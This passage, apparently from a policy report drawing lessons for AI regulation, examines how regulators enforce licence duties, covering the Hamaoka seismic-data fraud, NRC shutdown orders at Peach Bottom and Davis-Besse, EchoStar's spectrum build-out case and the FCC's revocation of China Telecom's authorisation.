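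The inspection found that the fraud had continued after the regulator began investigating, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026). In September Chubu withdrew its restart applications, and its president and chairman resigned. In November the industry ministry ordered the company to improve its operations. On 1 December Japanese media, citing unnamed sources, reported that the NRA's secretariat had rated the violation at the most serious of four levels (张, *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*, 2026). A penalty was expected by the end of the year.

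Licensing partly worked in this case. The reactors never restarted on the false estimate, because Chubu needed permission that the NRA could withhold. But the NRA had approved the estimate, and it might never have discovered the fraud without the whistleblower. It had also had a warning when another company rewrote borehole data for its Tsuruga 2 reactor. The NRA's *日本原子力発電株式会社敦賀発電所２号機ボーリング柱状図データ書換えに係る原子力規制検査の結果及び今後の対応* (2022) records that the agency decided in 2021 to check whether that company could trace its review documents back to the original survey data. The NRA approved Chubu's estimate less than a year after receiving the results of that check.

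### What inspectors need

Inspectors need a legal right of access that extends beyond the plant. At Hamaoka, the evidence was in computer files and the memories of office staff, so the NRA inspected Chubu's headquarters as well. Inspectors also depend on the company to keep the evidence. 张 reports that the committee couldn't reach a conclusion on 17 of the 225 assessments because it had too little material. A licence condition requiring companies to keep original data, including discarded results, would help, as would legal protection for employees who report misconduct.

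The regulator also needs people who understand the work well enough to question it. Hiroshi Yamagata, a safety engineer, told The Japan News (*Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data*, 2026) that estimating ground motion takes such specialised knowledge that colleagues within the company may have failed to check the estimates. Resident inspectors know their plant well, but few of them could redo an earthquake simulation. A regulator therefore needs both residents and specialists, and enough money to pay them to stay.

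Finally, the regulator and the industry need to agree in advance on how to measure severity, or they will argue about how serious every finding is. Nuclear regulators can use the chance of core damage, but inspectors inside AI companies would have no established equivalent. Even in nuclear power, that measure doesn't capture every serious violation. Chubu's false data didn't make an accident at a running reactor more likely, because the reactors were off. Japan and the United States therefore also grade violations by severity level, so the regulator can treat lying to it as serious even when the lie hasn't yet endangered anyone.

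## How a regulator orders a reactor to stop

Most reactors that stop for safety reasons do so without an order, because a repair deadline in the licence has run out or the owner has decided to stop. A regulator needs an order when the owner wants to keep the reactor running and no deadline in the licence requires a shutdown. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has very rarely issued one. In 2001 it drafted a shutdown order for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but accepted a later shutdown date instead. After the plant stopped, workers found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

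### The legal powers

The NRC can issue an order to change, suspend or revoke a licence under the procedure in eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*. The order must state its grounds, which can be violations or "potentially hazardous conditions", so the NRC doesn't have to show that the licensee broke a rule. The licensee normally has 20 days to answer under oath and can demand a hearing. But if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if the violation was wilful, the NRC can make the order take effect at once and hold the hearing afterwards.

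A company can challenge the immediate effect by arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". NRC staff must then persuade a presiding officer that they have adequate evidence. The officer can't suspend the order while considering the challenge, and a ruling in the company's favour has no effect until the commissioners act on it, so the reactor stays off in the meantime.

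Before the NRC revokes a licence under the Atomic Energy Act, it normally has to warn the licensee in writing and give it a chance to comply, unless the violation was wilful or public safety is at stake. Outsiders can petition the NRC to take enforcement action. In 2003 a petitioner accused Davis-Besse's owner of lying to the agency to keep the plant running. The NRC accepted the petition for review, but the company kept its licence.

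In Britain, condition 31 of the site licence lets the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) direct a licensee to shut down any plant, operation or process within a period ONR chooses. The licensee then needs ONR's consent to restart it. ONR can use this power on one process and leave the rest of the site working, which matters at sites like Sellafield, where workers have to keep looking after radioactive waste. Inspectors can also serve a prohibition notice if they believe an activity risks serious personal injury. The company can appeal to an employment tribunal, but the notice stays in force unless the tribunal suspends it. With these powers, ONR has little reason to revoke a whole licence.

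### Letters instead of orders

American regulators more often use a confirmatory action letter. The company agrees to take certain steps, such as keeping a reactor off until the NRC is satisfied, and the NRC confirms the agreement in writing. The letter doesn't bind the company as an order would, but if the company breaks the agreement, the NRC will probably issue one. After the discovery at Davis-Besse, the NRC used such a letter, dated 13 March 2002, to make the plant's restart subject to its approval.

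Letters are popular because they are quick and neither side has to litigate. The NRC doesn't have to set out formal charges or offer a hearing. Chilk's *Revisions to Procedures to Issue Orders* records that the commissioners also agreed the agency could demand information from a licensee without offering a hearing. Companies prefer letters too. An NRC engineer interviewed for the agency's Inspector General's report, *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), said an order would give a plant operator a "black eye", with bad local press and possibly a worse credit rating.

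The disadvantage is that the company helps to write the terms, and people living near the plant don't get a hearing either. A confirmatory order is a compromise in which the company consents to the order and gives up its right to a hearing and court review. The order then has the same force as one issued after a hearing. The NRC issued one modifying Davis-Besse's licence in 2004.

### Two cases in which the NRC issued the order

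On 13 March 1979, two weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down: Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia. The engineering firm Stone & Webster had used a computer program to check whether their pipes would survive an earthquake, but the program wrongly let a force in one direction cancel a force in the other. If sideways shaking put a stress of 10 on a pipe and vertical shaking put a stress of −8 on it, the program would give a total of 2. The accepted method squares the two numbers, adds them and takes the square root, which gives about 13. Some pipes might therefore have been much weaker than the calculations suggested.

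To restart, the owners had to redo the calculations and strengthen pipe supports where the new results required it. Maine Yankee was running again within about three months, while others stayed shut down until late summer or longer. The NRC had a relatively easy case to make, because anyone could check the arithmetic and the agency didn't need to show that a particular pipe would break.

On 24 March 1987 an NRC regional office received information that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping in the control room. Investigators confirmed this early in their inquiry, according to *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988). On 31 March the NRC ordered the plant's only running reactor to shut down within 36 hours (the other was already off for refuelling).

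The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) summarised its findings that control room staff had periodically slept or been inattentive for at least five months, particularly on the night shift, and that managers knew or should have known. An NRC official testified that a shift superintendent and three of the four reactor operators had once all dozed at the same time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. The NRC's stated reason for the order, repeated in its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), was that it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely. The order didn't depend on any broken equipment.

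The order required Philadelphia Electric to submit a detailed plan before asking to restart either reactor. *Nuclear Regulation* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the NRC had no criteria for what should happen next. The NRC approved the company's plan, inspected the plant several times and held public meetings. The company's changes included a new shift rotation and less comfortable chairs (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1989). In April 1989 the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to lift the order, but the plant had to complete a checklist of technical items before reaching full power (Los Angeles Times, *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*).

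The outage had lasted two years. The $1.25 million fine was a record at the time, but the owners must have lost far more in electricity sales. Between 1970 and 1987 the company had paid $485,000 in penalties for earlier violations at the plant, but these evidently hadn't fixed the problems.

A later audit, GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), counted the Peach Bottom order as the only enforcement order to shut down a working plant in the NRC's first 28 years. That count must exclude the 1979 shutdown orders, perhaps because they concerned a design error rather than misconduct. Even counting those, the NRC has ordered working plants to shut down only a handful of times.

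### Davis-Besse: the order the NRC didn't send

The Davis-Besse reactor had a steel lid six inches thick. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, passed through it to carry the control rods, which regulate the chain reaction. The cooling water contained boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel, so the lid had a thin stainless steel lining.

In early 2001 operators at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around the nozzles of two reactors. If a crack went all the way round, the pressure inside the reactor could eject the nozzle, and cooling water would escape through the hole. In August the NRC asked the owners of the 12 most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. The owners had to shut a reactor down to inspect its nozzles.

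By mid-November Davis-Besse was the only one of the 12 reactors with neither a completed inspection nor an agreed date for one. Its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until a refuelling outage at the end of March 2002. All six of the other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracks, and NRC staff told FirstEnergy that there was "a more than reasonable likelihood" that Davis-Besse had them too. On 16 November the director of the NRC's reactor office sent a draft shutdown order to his superiors. In his covering memo he called it "unacceptable" to run the plant past 31 December without the inspection. The agency's lawyers had no legal objection, and the draft went to the commissioners on 21 November.

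About six days later a senior NRC manager telephoned FirstEnergy's president, told him about the order and asked what the company could do to avoid it. FirstEnergy offered to shut the reactor down on 16 February, six weeks earlier than planned. Until then, it would run the reactor at 598°F instead of 605°F to slow the cracking, and have an operator ready to respond to an accident.

Between 12 and 16 NRC staff met on 28 November to discuss the offer, and voted twice. In the first vote, on whether to accept the offer or issue the order, three people chose the order. For the second, the manager running the meeting asked whether anyone thought a nozzle would be ejected, or something else serious would happen, before 16 February. Everyone agreed it was unlikely. The next day the director accepted the offer.

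The second vote shifted the burden of proof from FirstEnergy to the staff. The draft order had stated that FirstEnergy hadn't shown the plant was safe to run. The staff instead decided whether they expected an accident within seven weeks, a much easier test for a plant to pass.

Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February 2002. The cracking in its nozzles was roughly what NRC staff had predicted. But in March workers also found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the reactor's lid, where leaking acid had dissolved the full six inches of steel. Only the lining, less than half an inch thick, was holding in the cooling water. It hadn't been designed to do that and had begun to bulge and crack. The NRC later estimated that the lid could have lasted another two to 13 months, but warned that this was uncertain.

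The NRC allowed the plant to restart in March 2004, after FirstEnergy installed a new lid, replaced the plant's managers and improved its safety programmes. FirstEnergy also had to commission an independent assessment of the plant's safety culture every year for five years. The shutdown and preparations for restart cost the company about $640 million.

### Why the NRC held back

The Inspector General concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. Meserve (2003), the NRC's chairman, rejected this on behalf of all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, arguing that the staff had agreed to the delay only after they unanimously found no significant safety concern. GAO found nothing in the agency's records to settle the dispute, because the NRC had kept no minutes of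 the decisive meeting. The NRC didn't send FirstEnergy a written explanation of its decision until a year later.

The deadline was also a weakness. Staff had chosen 31 December because it gave owners five months to plan and because few teams could do the inspections. When the commissioners' advisers asked why the plant would be safe on that day but not a few days later, the staff had no good answer. The Inspector General thought they were defending the wrong point. The case for the order was that nobody had properly inspected the nozzles, which did not depend on the date.

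Many staff also told the Inspector General that they wouldn't act against a company without absolute proof of a violation. The plant's licence allowed no leak from the reactor's pressure boundary, so a confirmed leak would have forced a shutdown within 36 hours. But only an inspection with the reactor shut down could confirm a leak, a situation GAO called a Catch-22.

Meserve replied that the NRC doesn't need absolute proof, because the draft order relied on a potential hazard, not a proven leak. He was right about the law, but that makes the staff's behaviour harder to defend, since they seem to have held themselves to a stricter standard than the law required. One senior official said the agency tries to position itself for "a guaranteed win" in case a company challenges an order. The director of the reactor office told the Inspector General that he had never been ready to issue the order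 because he thought he lacked a regulatory basis for it. Meserve said that no senior colleague remembered the director raising this doubt, and that the NRC would have issued the order if FirstEnergy hadn't justified a later date.

Staff had little to guide them. According to GAO, the NRC had no procedure for deciding whether to shut down a plant, so they borrowed one for reviewing changes to licences. It had five safety principles, and the staff admitted that the plan to keep running didn't explicitly meet four of them. It also called for an estimate of the added risk, which the NRC worked out roughly as follows:

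- The chance that a cracked nozzle would cause a serious leak was about 1 in 50 a year.
- If that happened, the chance of damage to the reactor core was about 1 in 370.
- Multiplying the two gives an added chance of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 a year.

Under the borrowed procedure, the NRC would generally refuse a change that added more than 1 in 100,000 a year, so the added risk was over five times the limit. NRC officials argued that the risk would last only seven weeks, and they estimated it at 1 in 200,000 for that period. But GAO pointed to other NRC guidance, on temporary changes, under which that figure was ten times too high. GAO's consultants added that the true risk was higher because the estimate ignored corrosion.

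The measures FirstEnergy offered in exchange did little to reduce this risk. One NRC official described them to GAO as "window dressing". The staff did think an operator dedicated to emergency cooling would help, but after accepting the offer they learned that FirstEnergy meant to give the job to someone who had other duties.

The commissioners' best defence is that nobody at the NRC had predicted the cavity. Meserve called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the decision by what workers found later. This is partly fair, especially since FirstEnergy had given the NRC false information. But NRC inspectors had clues. They knew that workers had to clean boric acid off the plant's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, and that rust kept turning up in the filters of the radiation monitors. More importantly, one reason to insist on an inspection is that it may find a problem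 nobody has predicted.

### What stops and what doesn't

To shut down a reactor quickly, operators drop the control rods into the core, and the chain reaction ends within seconds. But the radioactive atoms left over from the chain reaction keep decaying and heating the fuel. This decay heat starts at about 6 or 7% of full power, or about 200 megawatts for a large reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat. It falls to roughly 1% of full power after an hour and half a percent after a day, then declines more and more slowly. After a month the fuel still gives off several megawatts, enough to boil away the water around it if the pumps stop.

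A shutdown order stops a reactor from producing electricity, but the reactor still needs its safety systems. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors that were running shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for their cooling systems, and three cores melted over the following days.

The fuel also usually stays on the site. Workers can move it from the reactor to a cooling pool, where it typically spends several years, and later to dry casks. The licensee remains responsible for cooling and guarding it. The Peach Bottom order, for example, required the company to tell the NRC how it would meet its obligations while the reactors were cold. Regulators therefore want the company to stay solvent and keep its licence.

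### Why companies obey and regulators hesitate

An owner has almost no way to defy a shutdown order. It can't move the reactor or secretly run it while it sends hundreds of megawatts to the grid. Resident inspectors can walk into the control room, and the reactor operators hold their own NRC licences and would risk their careers by disobeying. The order also applies during any legal challenge, so the owner can't keep the plant running by going to a hearing.

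This makes the threat of an order powerful. FirstEnergy's president told the Inspector General that he had promised to stop the plant before 31 December if NRC staff still weren't convinced it was safe, and that a telephone call would have been enough. The staff's worry about a court battle was unnecessary in this case. The NRC had this power without owning shares in FirstEnergy or having anyone on its board.

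Officials are reluctant to order a shutdown because it is such a severe step. The losses from an unnecessary shutdown are easier to see than an accident that a shutdown prevented. NRC staff considered how much FirstEnergy would lose if an inspection found no cracks, and FirstEnergy warned that an early shutdown might affect northwestern Ohio's winter electricity supply. A government that closes reactors may also have to defend itself in court for years, as Germany's did after its closures in 2011.

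A fixed limit in a licence can spare officials from having to decide whether to order a shutdown, but only when someone can measure what the limit covers. Davis-Besse's limit on leaks was as strict as possible, but it didn't help because nobody had looked in the right place. An order is most useful when the regulator has good reason to suspect a danger it can't yet measure, but that is also when officials find it hardest to justify one. GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance for these decisions. The NRC refused, saying its existing guidance was sufficient.

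## How build-out and public-interest duties on spectrum licences are enforced

Nuclear regulators sometimes have to make a licensee stop operating, but telecommunications regulators more often have to make one start, because a company that holds a radio frequency without using it prevents others from using it. Many spectrum licences therefore carry a build-out obligation, a duty to cover a stated share of people or territory by a stated date. In the United States, a company that misses the final date is supposed to lose its licence automatically. But when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigated the satellite and mobile company EchoStar in 2025, the company sold its licences for more than $40 billion.

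### Why spectrum licences carry duties

A company that has paid for a spectrum licence has a reason to use or sell it eventually, but not necessarily soon. It might leave the spectrum idle because it expects the price to rise or wants to keep the frequency away from a competitor. The US Communications Act therefore requires the FCC to set deadlines and penalties to prevent "stockpiling or warehousing" of spectrum.

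The other reason for coverage duties is that some places are unprofitable to serve. A mast in a remote valley can cost as much as one in a suburb and reach far fewer customers, so operators build in towns first. A coverage duty makes the operator pay for the valley mast too. The state bears some of this cost indirectly, since companies bid less at auction for a licence with expensive duties.

### How an American build-out obligation works

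The 600 MHz band is useful for rural coverage because its signals travel a long way. FCC rules give a licensee six years from the initial licence to offer service to 40% of the people in each licence area, and 12 years to reach 75%. The licensee proves it has met these targets by filing coverage maps and supporting documents.

If the licensee misses the interim target, its final deadline comes sooner. If it misses the final target, its licence for the whole area, including the parts it covers, terminates without a vote by the commissioners. It can't regain the licence if the FCC offers it again. A licensee that later stops serving customers for 180 consecutive days also loses its licence automatically.

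Because the target is based on population, not land area, an operator can often meet it by covering the towns. T-Mobile and an association of rural operators recently asked for geographic targets on some 600 MHz licences. The FCC refused, partly because it considers population a clearer measure.

The FCC can extend a build-out deadline if something outside the licensee's control caused the delay. Its rules forbid extensions on the grounds that the licensee intends to sell the licence. But the FCC can waive its rules, including that one, if it finds that a waiver would serve the public interest.

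Coverage filings can also be false. In 2015 an anonymous report accused Straight Path, which held hundreds of high-frequency licences, of claiming credit for equipment it had installed only briefly. Under a 2017 settlement, the company paid a $15 million penalty, gave up some licences and agreed to sell the rest and give the Treasury 20% of the proceeds. Verizon bought the company for about $3.1 billion, so the Treasury's share was roughly $600 million.

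### Dish's promise to build a fourth network

In 2019 T-Mobile was trying to buy Sprint, which would reduce the number of national mobile operators in the United States from four to three. The Justice Department wanted a new fourth operator. Dish, a satellite television company, held a lot of spectrum that it had barely used. It agreed to buy Sprint's prepaid business, Boost Mobile, and build a national 5G network, and the FCC extended its build-out deadlines.

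In exchange, Dish accepted stricter terms than other licensees. Companies can normally choose their technology, but Dish had to offer 5G broadband. By 14 June 2025 it had to cover at least 70% of the people in each of its licence areas in two bands and 75% in two others, according to a letter quoted in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *FCC to investigate Dish Network's compliance with federal requirements*. Dish promised to pay the Treasury up to $2.2 billion if it fell short, and not to sell one important group of licences for six years without the FCC's approval. The FCC made these commitments conditions of the licences in September 2020, according to its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) on the later sale to SpaceX.

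Dish met its 2023 target of covering 70% of the US population, according to Data Center Dynamics' *FCC approves EchoStar's 5G network build framework extension*. The 2025 target was harder because it applied to each licence area separately. Dish couldn't make up for an uncovered rural area by serving more people in a city.

In September 2024 EchoStar, which by then owned Dish, asked the FCC for more time to build its 5G network. FCC staff agreed three days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants EchoStar Request for 5G Buildout Extension* (2024). EchoStar promised to cover 80% of the population by the end of the year, offer a national plan with 30 gigabytes of data for $25 a month, and lease spectrum to small operators and Native American tribes. In return, the FCC moved the deadline for some of EchoStar's licences from June 2025 to December 2026, with a further extension to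 June 2028 if the company kept its promises. Brendan Carr, then one of the FCC's Republican commissioners, called this a "backroom deal", according to Fierce Network's *EchoStar*.

VTel, a small operator in Vermont, asked the FCC to reconsider the extension, arguing that staff had no authority to extend a deadline set by the commissioners. Two public-interest groups, Open Technology Institute and Public Knowledge (2025), argued that staff did have that authority. The FCC took almost 19 months to respond. Its *Order on Reconsideration* (2026) dismissed the petition because VTel hadn't shown that the extension directly harmed it, and did not decide whether staff had the authority.

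### The 2025 investigation and the sales

Carr, who became chairman of the FCC in January 2025, told Ergen on 9 May that staff would review whether EchoStar was meeting its 5G obligations. The next working day the FCC asked for comments on whether to let other satellite companies use EchoStar's 2 GHz band, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Reviews EchoStar's 2 GHz Spectrum Rights*. SpaceX had already petitioned for access to that band and complained that EchoStar underused it. An analyst quoted in Communications Daily's *SpaceX Seen as Benefactor in FCC Probe of EchoStar's 5G Buildout* (2025) said SpaceX had taken it upon itself to monitor EchoStar's build-out.

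Ergen replied that the network had 24,000 sites and reached more than 268 million people, according to TV Technology's *FCC Opens Review of EchoStar's 5G, Satellite Spectrum*. That is about 80% of the population, the share EchoStar had promised in 2024. A commentary published by the Yale Journal on Regulation criticised Carr for offering no meaningful statistics to show that EchoStar was hoarding spectrum, and for seeming unsure whether the 2019 or the 2024 commitments applied.

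The investigation hurt EchoStar before the FCC reached a decision. The company withheld interest payments of $326 million on 30 May and $183 million on 2 June, and newspapers reported that it was considering bankruptcy. On 26 June Carr said "all options are still on the table", according to Bloomberg Law's *FCC's Carr Says Agency Must Act 'Soon' on EchoStar Probe* (2025).

EchoStar agreed to sell licences to AT&T for about $23 billion on 26 August, and others to SpaceX for about $17 billion in September. Carr promptly ended the investigation. Broadband Breakfast's *Carr Ends EchoStar Probes* reports that he directed staff to find that EchoStar had satisfied its build-out obligations, "in view of the company's current FCC milestones". In November EchoStar added more licences to the SpaceX deal, raising the price of that sale to $19.6 billion.

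### What happened in 2026

FCC staff approved both sales on 12 May 2026 and rejected a request from the rural operators' association to reclaim and auction the licences. Some of EchoStar's deadlines had passed in June and October 2025. For each affected licence, EchoStar had either filed a notice that it had built what it promised or asked for another extension, and the FCC treated the licences as active. The FCC then set new deadlines for the buyers and declared EchoStar's filings moot, so it never ruled on whether EchoStar had met its original duties.

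AT&T closed its purchase of the 600 MHz licences on 28 July 2026 and has ten years from then to cover 75% of the people in each licence area. This moves the deadline for that coverage from June 2025 to July 2036. Across all the areas combined, AT&T must cover 40% of the people within three years of closing and 75% within five. The FCC (2026) described this schedule as years faster than its rules ordinarily require after an auction, which is true if the count starts at the sale.

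SpaceX plans to connect phones directly to satellites, so the FCC replaced the company's duty to build ground stations with tests of signal quality, speed and efficient use of the spectrum. By November 2036, people outdoors must be able to get a good signal 90% of the time across 90% of each licence area. If SpaceX misses earlier targets, that deadline can be brought forward by up to three years. If it misses the final targets for a licence, that licence terminates. SpaceX must also support its coverage maps with measurements or other data from real service. The FCC declined to make AT&T verify its coverage with drive tests, in which crews measure the signal from a moving vehicle.

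Meanwhile, EchoStar was dismantling the network it had built to keep its licences. Dish Wireless, the subsidiary responsible for the network, and its affiliates had spent more than $13 billion between 2020 and 2025. From September 2025, Dish Wireless told thousands of tower owners and other contractors that it no longer had to honour their contracts, and more than 200 lawsuits followed. Dish Wireless filed for bankruptcy on 30 June 2026. On 17 July, a federal judge ended EchoStar's separate obligation to operate a mobile network, which dated from the T-Mobile merger, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EchoStar, AT&T Close $23 Billion Spectrum Sale* (2026).

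The FCC had foreseen part of this problem and approved the sales on condition that EchoStar put $2.4 billion into a trust for the companies that had built and serviced the network. EchoStar then told the bankruptcy court that the trust could also go towards a loan between two of its own subsidiaries, on which $8.8 billion was outstanding. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) of 30 July ruled this out. Because EchoStar needed the FCC's consent to transfer its licences, the agency could demand money that the original licences hadn't required.

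### Enforcement or pressure to sell?

EchoStar says it made the deals after Carr told it to sell or face revocation. *EchoStar sell-off shows inefficiencies of exclusive spectrum* (RCR Wireless News, 2026) says the company sold before it could be forced to.

There is a reasonable case for calling this enforcement. Build-out duties exist to get spectrum into use, and the buyers are more likely than EchoStar to use it. AT&T deployed EchoStar's 3.45 GHz spectrum at 23,000 sites within weeks of announcing the purchase. Revoking the licences could have taken much longer. It would have required a hearing, and a bankruptcy might have tied up the licences in court for years, as NextWave's did two decades earlier.

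However, the FCC never found a breach, and it ended the investigation when EchoStar sold spectrum, not when it built more. The 3.45 GHz band wasn't among those with a June 2025 deadline. If the licences had terminated, the FCC could have auctioned them and sent the proceeds to the Treasury. Instead, EchoStar received the sale price and, unlike in the Straight Path sale, the Treasury got no share. The sales also ended the plan for a fourth national network, which was the reason for Dish's special duties.

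The FCC's treatment of EchoStar looks more like pressure to sell than enforcement of a duty, but the pressure was very effective. Without owning any of EchoStar, the FCC got it to give up the business it had spent years building. A minority shareholder could hardly have forced that on a company controlled by its founder, Ergen. This power worries anyone who thinks a regulator should have to prove a breach first, particularly when a competitor that complained about the licensee ends up with its spectrum.

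### Smaller threats in Britain and Germany

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, handled a missed target more simply. O2's 3G licence required it to cover 80% of the population by the end of 2007, but it reached only about 76%. In early 2008 Ofcom gave O2 until the end of June to reach 80% and said it would otherwise shorten the licence by four months. O2 had paid about £4 billion for a licence lasting roughly 20 years, so four months was worth tens of millions of pounds. O2 met the target, and Ofcom didn't shorten the licence.

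Ofcom's threat to shorten the licence by four months was credible partly because it was modest. The change would have taken effect more than a decade later, so it wouldn't have cut off any customers in 2008, whereas revoking the licence would have harmed the people the coverage duty was meant to help.

Britain has also used licence duties to improve rural coverage. O2 bought a 4G licence in 2013 that required it to provide indoor coverage to 98% of the population by the end of 2017. In 2020 all four national operators agreed to licence conditions requiring each to cover 88% of the country's land by mid-2024 and 90% by early 2027. Ofcom can fine an operator up to 10% of its relevant revenue for a breach. The government promised to pay for new masts where no operator had a signal, so the operators didn't bear the whole cost of covering the least profitable areas.

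1&1, a newcomer in Germany much like Dish, bought spectrum in 2019 and had to put 1,000 5G sites into operation by the end of 2022, but it had three by then. The company blamed Vantage Towers, which was supposed to provide most of the sites and belonged largely to 1&1's competitor Vodafone. In 2023 the regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, opened proceedings that could lead to a fine. 1&1 reached 1,000 sites about a year late and kept its spectrum.

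A regulator can easily check a site count, but it also has to decide who is at fault for a shortfall. It may be reluctant to punish a newcomer harshly because it wants the competition the newcomer would bring. Dish benefited from this reluctance in 2024.

### Broadcasters and the public interest

American radio and television stations have a much vaguer duty, to serve the public interest. The FCC has renewed many thousands of their licences and refused very few, and one of the best-known refusals wasn't really the FCC's decision.

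WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, supported segregation and kept civil rights views off the air in a city with a large Black population. The United Church of Christ and local residents opposed renewing its licence in 1964. The FCC wouldn't let them take part in the proceedings and renewed the licence for a year. A federal appeals court ruled in 1966 that viewers had a right to be heard. The FCC then held a hearing and renewed the licence again, but the court threw out that renewal in 1969.

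RKO General lost a licence mainly because it had been dishonest with the FCC. In 1980 the FCC refused to renew RKO's television licences in Boston, New York and Los Angeles, citing misconduct by RKO and its parent company. An appeals court upheld only the Boston refusal, on the ground that RKO had withheld information from the FCC. While the FCC spent several more years considering whether RKO was fit to hold its other licences, RKO sold most of those stations and so, like EchoStar, was paid for licences it might have lost.

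The FCC rarely refuses to renew a station's licence, partly because the First Amendment limits what it can demand of the station's programmes, and because closing a station is a drastic response to most failings. Since 1996 the law has also required the FCC to renew a licence if the station has served the public interest and has no serious violations or pattern of abuse, and the FCC can't compare the station with a rival applicant before deciding.

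Officials can still use a vague duty to apply pressure. In September 2025 Carr suggested that stations carrying Jimmy Kimmel's talk show could face FCC action over Kimmel's remarks about the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. ABC suspended the show the same day and brought it back the following week. The FCC hadn't found that any station had breached its licence.

### What makes a duty hold

Only a few of these companies lost a licence for failing in their duties. WLBT's owner and RKO did, and Straight Path surrendered some of its licences. Ofcom only threatened to shorten O2's licence, and the FCC threatened to revoke EchoStar's but never did. Smaller American companies lose licences automatically when they miss a deadline and file nothing, but they have less at stake and fewer lawyers.

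A measurable target makes a licence duty much easier to enforce. O2 couldn't plausibly deny that 76% fell short of its 80% target, whereas a broadcaster can argue for years about whether it has served the public interest. But a company can meet its target without achieving what the regulator wanted. EchoStar's network reached most Americans, yet its Boost Mobile service had only about 7.5 million subscribers, and the FCC still called the spectrum underused. If the FCC cared about how many people used the network, it should have set a target for that.

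Automatic loss of a licence is a weaker penalty than it sounds, because a company can benefit when the regulator is slow to decide. EchoStar's licences stayed active after their deadlines because its requests were still pending, whereas a reactor under a repair deadline has to stop while the regulator decides, which hurts the company. A firmer rule would suspend at least the right to sell the licence until the regulator had decided whether the company met its target. It would also require the commissioners to vote on any long extension and publish their reasons, and would let competitors such as VTel challenge the result.

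## How telecom authorisations are withdrawn for national security

A government can withdraw a telecommunications company's authorisation because it distrusts the company's owner, even if the company is serving its customers well. In 2021 and 2022 the FCC revoked the authorisations of four Chinese state-owned carriers, mainly for this reason. Britain had a similar worry about the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, but it let operators keep running their networks and ordered them to remove Huawei's equipment.

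### Section 214 and Team Telecom

Section 214 of the US Communications Act requires a carrier to have the FCC's authorisation to operate a line for interstate or foreign communications. It applies to common carriers, which offer service to the public generally, but not to companies that negotiate private contracts with selected customers.

Carriers do not have to apply for authorisation to provide domestic service in the United States. In 1999 the FCC authorised all of them at once but kept the power to withdraw the authorisation from any of them. The FCC recalled in 2026 that it had wanted to open the market while still being able to stop "extremely abusive practices against consumers". Carriers still have to apply to provide service between the United States and other countries.

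If the applicant has significant foreign owners, the FCC asks the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Defense whether it poses a security risk. Officials call this group Team Telecom. An executive order in April 2020 turned it into a formal committee, with 120 days for an initial review and another 90 for difficult cases. The 120 days start only when the applicant has answered the committee's questions, so a review can take much longer. The FCC announced one application for an undersea cable in April 2025, and only in late September did the committee report that its initial review was under way.

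Team Telecom often recommends approval on condition that the company accepts a mitigation agreement, a set of security promises. A recent agreement might require the company to:

- store American customers' records in the United States;
- get the government's approval before it buys important equipment or gives foreign staff access to its network;
- appoint a security officer who is a US citizen;
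- pay for outside audits.

The FCC then makes the agreement a condition of the authorisation, so a company that breaks its promises to the Justice Department can lose its right to operate.

China Mobile applied for an authorisation in 2011. Team Telecom recommended refusal in 2018 because Chinese ownership made the company "subject to exploitation, influence, and control by the Chinese government", words that the D.C. Circuit (2023), a federal appeals court in Washington, later quoted. The FCC refused the application in May 2019. China Mobile had not yet started the business it sought authorisation for, whereas the FCC's next target had been operating in the United States for almost two decades.

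### The China Telecom case

China Telecom Americas leased lines from other carriers and sold data links to businesses. It also resold mobile service, and many of its mobile customers had chosen it for its Chinese-language support. Its parent company was publicly listed, but the Chinese state held about 71% of the shares through another company.

When the group reorganised in 2007, the FCC made its approval conditional on a three-page letter of assurances to the Justice Department, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. The letter contained five promises, which the FCC's *Order on Revocation and Termination* (2021) sets out. The company would:

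- make its records on American customers available in the United States when US authorities lawfully demanded them;
- take "all practicable measures" to prevent unauthorised access to communications and records;
- not give records to a foreign government without the consent of US agencies or a US court;
- keep a contact in the United States to handle wiretap orders and subpoenas;
- tell the agencies about material changes and about anything it did that required notice or an application to the FCC.

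Thirteen years later, the FCC began the process of revoking the authorisations:

1. On 9 April 2020 the executive agencies recommended revocation. They submitted public evidence and a classified appendix.
2. On 24 April FCC staff gave the company 30 days to explain why the agency shouldn't start revocation proceedings. It replied in June with a 72-page brief and 15 exhibits.
3. In December the commissioners decided that this hadn't answered their concerns. They opened the proceedings and invited public comments, and the company filed another 62 pages the following March.
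4. On 26 October 2021 the commissioners voted to revoke. They published the order on 2 November and gave the company 60 days to stop.
5. The company asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the order, but the court refused, according to Law Street Media. The order therefore took effect in January 2022, 11 months before the court ruled on the case.

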